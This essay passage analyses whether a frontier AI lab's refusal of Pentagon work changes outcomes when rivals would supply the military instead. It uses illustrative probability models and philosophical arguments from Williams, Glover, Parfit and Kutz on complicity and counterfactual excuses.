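The basic example assumes that a good competitor is willing to step in. Suppose instead that five labs could each supply everything the military needs, and that each has a 50% chance of refusing, independently of the others. One lab's refusal leaves the military without a frontier lab only if the other four refuse too. The chance of that is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/16, or about 6%. If each lab had a 90% chance of refusing, the chance would be about 66%.

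But labs do not decide independently. If one lab's refusal encourages the other four, raising each one's probability of refusing from 0.5 to 0.7, the chance that all four join it rises to 24%. If the government punishes the first lab and the probability falls to 0.3, the chance is below 1%. Labs faced both pressures in February 2026, when employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies to join Anthropic while the Pentagon was threatening to blacklist it.

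One lab's refusal to do military work can spread to other labs through their staff. Engineers who object to the work may leave a lab that accepts it, which makes accepting less attractive. But engineers who want to do the work may join that lab, and then the refusal mainly changes who works where. A shared standard can help because each lab can keep to it without expecting a competitor to undercut it, although competitors who agree to boycott a customer may break antitrust law. A statute goes further because it binds every lab it covers. Once it is in force, no single lab's willingness affects the outcome, though a lab might have helped to get it passed.

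Labs can also make the same choice without influencing one another, because they react to the same news. Suppose each lab has a 90% chance of refusing when the public is angry about a war, and a 10% chance in calmer times. If the two moods are equally likely, each lab still refuses half the time, but the chance that the other four all refuse is 33%, compared with 6% when they decide independently.

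Counting only the cases in which every lab refuses leaves out much of the effect, because some labs' models are better than others. Suppose the best lab's model is worth 1, the other four are worth 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the best open-weight model is worth 0.6. The military uses the best model it can get. If the top lab leaves and each of the others refuses with a probability of one half, the replacement is worth 0.88 on average, not 0.95. Using *q* = 0.88 in the basic example raises the loss from 3.65 months to 4.8, or 20% of the two years.

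### One lab and all labs

For the same five labs, the effect of leaving together is larger than the sum of the effects of leaving separately. If only the top lab leaves, the military loses 3.65 months. If only one of the other four leaves, it loses nothing, because it was using the top lab's model anyway. The five separate effects add up to 3.65 months. But if all five leave together, the military has to use the open-weight model and loses 2.8 + 17 × 0.4 = 9.6 months, or 40% of the two years.

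So every lab could correctly say that its own departure would make little or no difference to the military, even though all the labs together make a large difference. No lab's estimate includes the extra six months, because each is calculated as if the other labs stay.

When there are thousands of small contributors, each has a small chance of changing the outcome. An employer may ignore one extra applicant but lower its wages when 1,000 arrive, so one of them must have triggered the change. The economics article from 80,000 Hours concludes that each applicant has, on average, a thousandth of the effect of all 1,000. This reasoning suits a lab's employees better than the labs themselves, because there are only a few labs. About 4,000 people signed the letter against Project Maven, and Google would probably have left the project even if any one of them had not signed. But a signature has its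 average effect only if the total might be near the threshold for changing the decision, and the letter from nearly 600 Google employees in 2026 may have been far from it.

Joint action also works better when it includes buyers. The speaker in an 80,000 Hours interview estimated that cutting demand, labour and capital by 1% each would reduce an industry's output by roughly 1%. Each cut accounts for only part of that reduction, so one cut alone would achieve less.

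*Partners, Not Rivals* reaches a similar conclusion about fossil fuels. If a country limits only its production, producers elsewhere sell more, and if it limits only its consumption, consumers elsewhere burn more. Economists call this leakage. In the article's theoretical model, equally ambitious limits on both can eliminate it. For military AI, labs could refuse to sell a surveillance tool while Congress barred the Pentagon from buying one, which would leave no unmet demand for a competitor to supply.

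### Effects that the formula leaves out

The formula measures how much AI a military has, but people who argue about military AI usually care about how the military uses it. If the replacement supplier has looser terms of use, the difference a lab makes can therefore be larger, even if the replacement works just as well. Looser terms can also mean that a lab's refusal increases harm. Suppose a departure cuts the military's use of AI by 15%, but the new supplier's looser contract increases the harm from each use by 20%. Total harm is then 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02 times what it was, or 2% higher. Refusal would still reduce harm if the increase per use were below about 18%. For Claude in early 2026, the increase was probably close to zero, because Anthropic's two bans had hardly affected how the military used it.

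Supporters of military AI care more about America's lead over its rivals, who may respond to a lab's help. If they match half of what the lab adds, the lab's contribution to that lead shrinks from 3.65 months to about 1.8. If they add more than the lab did, its help reduces America's lead. One contract is unlikely to provoke such a response, because China's military was already buying AI for its own reasons. The response to all American labs together could be much larger.

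A lab's advances can also reach rivals through distillation and published research, whether or not the lab works for the Pentagon. This makes the lab's contribution to America's lead smaller, because its help gives an advantage only until rivals catch up. The lab's military work could even reduce the lead if the contracts helped it advance faster and a rival's army used the leaked advances sooner than the American one did. That seems unlikely while Pentagon contracts are a small part of the leading labs' business.

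A lab's influence with the government is the hardest effect to estimate. A lab that stays may persuade officials to test a model longer or write a clearer limit, which makes its participation matter more. But the Stimson Center identifies a tension between "someone else will sell it" and "selling gives us influence", because a supplier has leverage only if the buyer would find it hard to manage without it. In the basic example, the Pentagon would accept terms that made it lose up to 3.65 months of capability to keep the lab. With rival models already installed, it would accept a loss of only 0.64 months.

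Labs can have influence without such leverage, since officials may trust a partner's advice. Anthropic lost much of its access to those officials when the Pentagon blacklisted it. A refusal can also have influence by drawing attention to a problem, as Anthropic's did before OpenAI negotiated tighter wording on domestic surveillance. The effect of either lab's choice therefore depended partly on what the other did.

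## If someone else would do it anyway, is it right to take part?

Even if a lab's refusal would barely hinder a military, the argument for taking part still depends on the moral principle that a developer does no serious wrong by contributing to something that would happen in much the same way without its help. Philosophers have argued about this principle for more than fifty years, and one of their standard examples is a job in weapons research.

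### George and the weapons laboratory

The philosopher Bernard Williams devised the example of George for a debate with J. J. C. Smart, a utilitarian, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older man doesn't much like them either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on whatever George does, and that if George refuses, the post will go to a man with no scruples who would probably push the research faster.

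Consequentialists judge an act by its outcome, and utilitarians are consequentialists who measure the outcome in happiness. Williams thinks they would find it obvious that George should take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive later. If George refused, another man would speed up the research, and they would count that as a consequence of George's refusal even though George didn't do the work himself. Williams calls this negative responsibility, the idea that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do themselves.

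George might feel terrible about the job, but a utilitarian can give that little weight, because if taking the job is right, his guilt rests on a mistake. Utilitarians can also accuse people who refuse such offers of squeamishness. Williams replies that the reluctance of a person like George expresses his belief that the work is wrong, and that he does not experience it as mere discomfort. Anyone who treats it as mere discomfort has already accepted utilitarianism, so the accusation adds no new argument.

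Williams's main objection is about integrity, by which he means the connection between a person's actions and their deepest commitments. If George has built part of his life around opposing these weapons, Williams thinks it is absurd to demand that he drop this because another man's plans have changed which choice has the best consequences. Williams concludes that the utilitarian answer is wrong for George.

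Commitments do not always take priority, however. In Williams's companion example, a traveller called Jim finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one. Williams supposes that Jim probably should, though he denies that this is obvious. He suggests it may matter that the captives are real people in front of Jim, but gives no rule for telling cases like Jim's from cases like George's.

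Integrity in this sense applies better to individuals than to companies. An engineer can organise a life around a cause, but a company's policy belongs to many people who disagree, and managers can reverse it, as Google's managers did with its pledge on weapons. Williams's argument therefore supports the choice of a scientist such as Joseph Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project without slowing it, more clearly than it supports any particular policy for a lab.

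### A hundred bandits and ten thousand beans

Jonathan Glover defended the consequentialist side in a 1975 essay, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", which later appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). People were then defending British arms sales to South Africa under apartheid by saying that someone else would make the sales anyway. Glover notes that the same excuse would cover a hired killer or a police torturer, since someone will always take such jobs. Most people would not accept it from a torturer, but he thinks it is surprisingly hard to say what is wrong with it.

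Glover distinguishes "my act makes only a tiny difference" from "my act makes no difference at all". In his example of tiny differences, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit eats one villager's meal. A week later they return, now with moral doubts. Each plate holds 100 beans, and Glover describes the pleasure of eating a single bean as "below the discrimination threshold", meaning too small to notice (quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013). So each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers lose all 10,000 beans, as they did the week before, but every bandit can say he did nobody any noticeable harm.

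Glover thinks each bandit has still done a hundredth of the total harm, which is one whole lunch. His principle of divisibility holds that when harm builds up by degrees, a person who contributes an unnoticeable part of it is responsible for that fraction. If 500 engineers at a lab each bring a harmful targeting system forward by half a day, it arrives 250 days sooner, and each engineer would be wrong, like the bandits, to count their own contribution as nothing.

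The principle does not settle whether it is right for a supplier to take part when a rival would fully replace it. A bandit who stays at home leaves 100 beans on the plates, but none if another bandit is waiting to take his place.

Glover answers the claim that taking a weapons research job makes "no difference at all" by pointing to side effects. A scientist who turns down the job could do more useful research, while the person who takes it might not have chosen useful work otherwise. Refusing on principle can slightly lower the standing of weapons research among colleagues, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job intending to work slowly would have to deceive people for years, and the habit of deceit may spread to the rest of their life.

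Some side effects also reinforce themselves, and Glover calls these spirals. Voters leave a small party because others have left, which leads still more to leave. Engineers might leave a project in the same way, but Glover warns that usually nobody can tell where a spiral will start or how fast it will go.

Glover accepts that "someone else would do it anyway" is sometimes a good enough excuse. If a scientist is obscure, has a large family to support and has almost no chance of other work, the good effects of taking the job may outweigh the bad ones. Glover refuses to rule this out by asking "what if everyone did that?", because that question can lead to disastrous advice. For example, a country that disarmed alone because universal disarmament would be good might be destroyed. He also rejects absolute bans, partly because the list of forbidden acts would be enormous and nobody has explained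 how to choose what goes on it.

A frontier lab does not fit this exception well, because it has other customers and its choices make the news. Williams thought George's example would count for little because his position was not public enough. He added that the force of an example depends on publicity and on the status of the person who acts, and a leading lab has plenty of both.

### Clean hands

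Glover also replies to Williams by discussing a line from Alexander Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, in which a simple, courageous man lets the lie come into the world, "but not through me". A person who follows this principle may keep his hands clean while other people suffer for it. Glover compares him to the old woman in a story in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. An angel is using an onion to pull her out of a lake of fire when other sinners grab hold of her. She kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks.

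Glover doubts that people lose their integrity whenever they overrule a moral feeling. Someone who is repelled by animal experiments may consider their medical value and decide that the reaction was exaggerated. He also separates judging a person from judging an act, so we can admire a man who cannot bring himself to shoot a captive and still think he should have.

The charge of self-indulgence works only if refusing leaves other people worse off. If Jim refuses, nineteen more people die. But if a rival would completely replace a lab that refused, no one is worse off, and it is hard to call the lab's refusal self-indulgent. People who say that refusal changes nothing therefore weaken the best consequentialist objection to refusing.

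### Acts that do harm only together

Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes two people who shoot a third at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have been fatal, so each gunman can truthfully say that holding fire would have changed nothing. Parfit thinks it absurd that neither did wrong. He argues that an act can be wrong, even if it harms nobody by itself, because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. In another example, a thousand torturers each press a button that makes a thousand victims' pain imperceptibly worse. Together they cause agony, and Parfit thinks each acts as wrongly as if he had tortured one victim alone.

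This approach needs a rule for who belongs to the group. The two gunmen's victim would also have survived if the gunmen and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire did nothing wrong. Parfit therefore counts only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. That group includes both gunmen but not Astaire.

Some of the firms that supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks could find themselves in a position similar to the gunmen's in one respect. If several supplied models for the same wrongful use, and any one model would be enough, none could excuse itself by pointing to the others, because the others could offer the same excuse.

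The case is harder when a rival would supply the tool only if the first lab refused, because the harm would happen either way. Any group that could have prevented the harm must include the rival, which has done nothing except be willing to supply the tool. Parfit's rule covers acts that people perform, so it doesn't directly address an excuse based on what a rival would have done.

Another problem for the rule is that the smallest group may be the army alone, since the harm would not have happened if the army had acted differently. The rule would then excuse every supplier, even one that nobody could have replaced, which seems too lenient.

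A lab is also seldom certain that a rival will step in. Parfit argues that small chances matter when the stakes are high. An engineer should not ignore a one-in-a-million chance that a part will fail if the failure could kill a million people. A 6% chance that no rival replaces a lab would matter a lot if the tool might kill hundreds. But Hedden argues in *Consequentialism and Collective Action* that expected values fail in some cases that involve infinite values, and that not every collective problem has a threshold at which one more person makes the outcome worse. Hedden still thinks consequentialists can generally forbid people from opting out of their share.

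### Complicity

Other philosophers think it is irrelevant whether someone else would do it anyway. Under Christopher Kutz's Complicity Principle, a person who intentionally participates in a wrong is accountable for what the group does, "independently of the actual difference I make". In *Complicitous Accountability* (2000), Kutz applies this to the Allied bombing of Dresden and holds each participant accountable for the firestorm.

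Pauer-Studer, in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, discusses two of Kutz's examples that are closer to AI. In one, an engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some go into land mines. In the other, Miriam, who has pacifist leanings, works in a university laboratory on technology that the Defense Department funds and will probably use in weapons. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work there makes sense only as part of the larger project, so she shares responsibility for it.

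Pauer-Studer thinks Kutz relies too much on people's intentions and psychology, because some people deceive themselves easily. She would ask whether a person's description of the job is coherent, given the organisation's aims and rules. A lab that sells a chatbot for travel forms can coherently call itself a supplier of general-purpose software. Once it sends engineers to help officers find targets, that description no longer covers what it does.

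In *Causeless complicity* (2007), Kutz applies the argument to criminal law. Someone who gives a burglar a spare set of tools, in case the first set breaks, can be an accomplice even if the burglar never needs them. Kutz's main case is the American government lawyers who wrote memoranda defending abusive interrogations after the 11 September 2001 attacks. Many of the abuses would probably have happened without the lawyers' approval, but he thinks the lawyers are still morally tainted by them.

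The legal philosopher John Gardner disagrees, arguing in *Complicity and Causality* (2007) that accomplices always make a causal contribution by affecting what the main wrongdoer does. An accomplice can make such a contribution even if someone else could have taken their place. Kutz points out that a person whose tools a burglar used was necessary to that particular burglary, even if the burglar could have committed a similar one with other tools. In the same way, a lab could have contributed to a particular strike even if the army would have carried out a similar one with a rival's software.

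Complicity can also be justified. Chiara Lepora, a doctor, and the philosopher Robert Goodin argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2013) that contributing to someone else's wrongdoing is wrong in itself but may still be right if it is the only way to achieve a greater good. They test this on aid organisations in Rwandan refugee camps controlled by perpetrators of the genocide, and on doctors who treat people undergoing torture and who could avoid complicity only by abandoning their patients.

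By this standard, a lab has to name a good that its participation achieves, such as fewer mistaken strikes, and explain why it could not achieve that good in a less compromising way. The fact that a rival would do the same work is not enough on its own. Lepora and Goodin also stress that some forms of complicity are much worse than others, so a lab might be justified in selling translation software but not a system that recommends whom to kill.

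### A lab and a targeting tool

Suppose an army at war asks a lab for software that recommends targets, and a rival will supply a slightly less accurate tool if the lab refuses. The table covers two such wars, with invented figures for how many civilians the army would kill by mistake in a year. The tool mainly lets the army strike far more targets in the first war, while in the second it mainly makes each strike more accurate.

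| Who supplies the tool | Deaths in the first war | Deaths in the second war |
|---|---|---|
| The lab | 90 | 90 |
| The rival | 100 | 100 |
| Nobody | 40 | 120 |

A simple consequentialist compares only the first two rows. If everything else is equal, the lab should supply the tool in both wars, because doing so saves ten lives each time. To reach this answer, the lab needs to forecast how its own tool and its rival's will perform, and what the rival will do. Glover would also consider what else the lab's engineers could work on, and whether other companies would follow its example.

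Parfit's idea of a set of acts makes the bottom row relevant too. In the second war, the suppliers together save lives, so their combined effect gives the lab no reason to refuse. In the first, their willingness to supply the tool leads to at least 50 more deaths, but the lab's own participation still saves ten lives. Parfit discusses a similar conflict, in which one man has given a victim a fatal poison. A second man can save a third person's life, but only by an act that also kills the victim, painlessly and a few minutes before the poison would. Parfit thinks the second man should act, because he saves someone else and leaves the victim no worse off. A lab has a similar defence if it really saves ten lives, but not if its tool is no better than its rival's, in which case it is closer to the second gunman.

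For Kutz, the most important question is whether the army is doing wrong. Accidental deaths in a just and careful war are terrible but may not be wrongs. If officers approve each target after 20 seconds, as some Israeli officers reportedly did, the deaths are much harder to defend. A lab that knowingly supports the practice then shares responsibility for all 90 deaths, whether its involvement changes the total by ten or not at all. Williams would also ask what the people doing the work have committed themselves to, which a table of deaths doesn't show.

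The excuse therefore depends on the facts a lab is least able to discover, such as how an army uses its model on classified networks. A lab can more easily find out what kind of operation it is joining, though secrecy may hide some of that too.

### If refusal changes nothing, so does joining

A lab's participation changes the outcome exactly as much as its refusal would, in the opposite direction. If the army would be just as strong without the lab, the lab does not make the country safer by taking part. Nor does it protect civilians if they would be in the same danger without it. A lab cannot consistently tell critics that its work makes no difference and tell the government that its work is vital, unless it means different things by the two claims.

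George's older colleague comes close to this mistake. He says that George's refusal will not make the laboratory go away, and also that George would slow the research down. Both can be true, but then George's choice affects how fast the research goes, and the argument for taking the job is that he would do less harm than whoever would take it instead. A lab can likewise argue that the military will have AI either way, but that its own contract would contain better limits. To support that argument, the lab needs evidence about the limits and whether they work.

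If a lab's participation truly changes nothing, the only reasons left for it to join are its own, such as revenue. George, the chemist in Bernard Williams's example, has a much better reason to take a job in weapons research, since his children are suffering, but Williams still thinks he should refuse.

Parfit describes a rescue that makes the same point about doing good. A hundred miners are trapped, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. Four people are ready to go. A fifth who joins them might claim credit for twenty of the lives saved but adds nothing, so if he could save ten people elsewhere, he should go there instead. A lab that expects its competitors to defend the country just as well has a similar reason to put its engineers to work on medicine or AI safety.

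### The duty to help with defence

The arguments so far all rest on the premise that military work needs an excuse. Many people would start from the opposite premise. International law recognises a state's right to defend itself, and protecting people from invasion is one of a government's most basic tasks. On this view, a lab has to justify withholding useful technology from a legitimate defence. Alexander Karp's complaint about engineers who refuse military work is stronger as a version of this argument than as a claim that refusal is futile.

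Negative responsibility supports the duty. If Ukraine could stop more missiles with a lab's help, a consequentialist would count deaths from the missiles that got through as a result of the lab's refusal. This case is more like Jim's than George's because the people at risk are real and are asking for help.

A second argument is based on fairness. Parfit lists national defence among the goods that everyone enjoys whether or not they contribute, so each person is tempted to let others contribute. Glover discusses an argument by the philosopher David Lyons that people who benefit from a shared practice have some duty to take part, even if it would succeed without them. Lyons compares this to pushing a car uphill. If six people are enough and eight have offered, it seems unfair for two to stand and watch.

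Glover accepts this for pushing the car, because the others have to push harder, but not for voting, because one person staying at home doesn't make it harder for anyone else to vote. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of teaching notes on the essay, objects that a person who cares about fairness may think it unfair not to do one's part even if this burdens nobody. A lab that turns down the Pentagon is an unusual free-rider, because it gives up a profitable contract and the competitor that takes the work is usually glad to have it. The complaint of unfairness is stronger if soldiers end up with worse equipment, because they bear the danger.

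The duty also leaves open what a lab has to contribute. A company can pay taxes, protect hospitals from hackers or supply translation software without building every tool an army asks for. Anthropic did extensive military work while refusing two uses. Someone who thinks defence is a duty can still believe it doesn't include mass surveillance of citizens. Above all, the duty depends on the defence being legitimate. The same software can help repel or carry out an invasion, and a lab that signs an "all lawful uses" contract does so before it knows which wars its model will be used in.

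If Parfit is right, "someone else will do it" is also a better excuse for staying out of a just defence than for joining an unjust attack. He holds that a person has no moral reason to join a group that is doing good if the group already has more members than it needs. But when two gunmen shoot someone at the same time and either bullet would have killed, he holds that both act wrongly.
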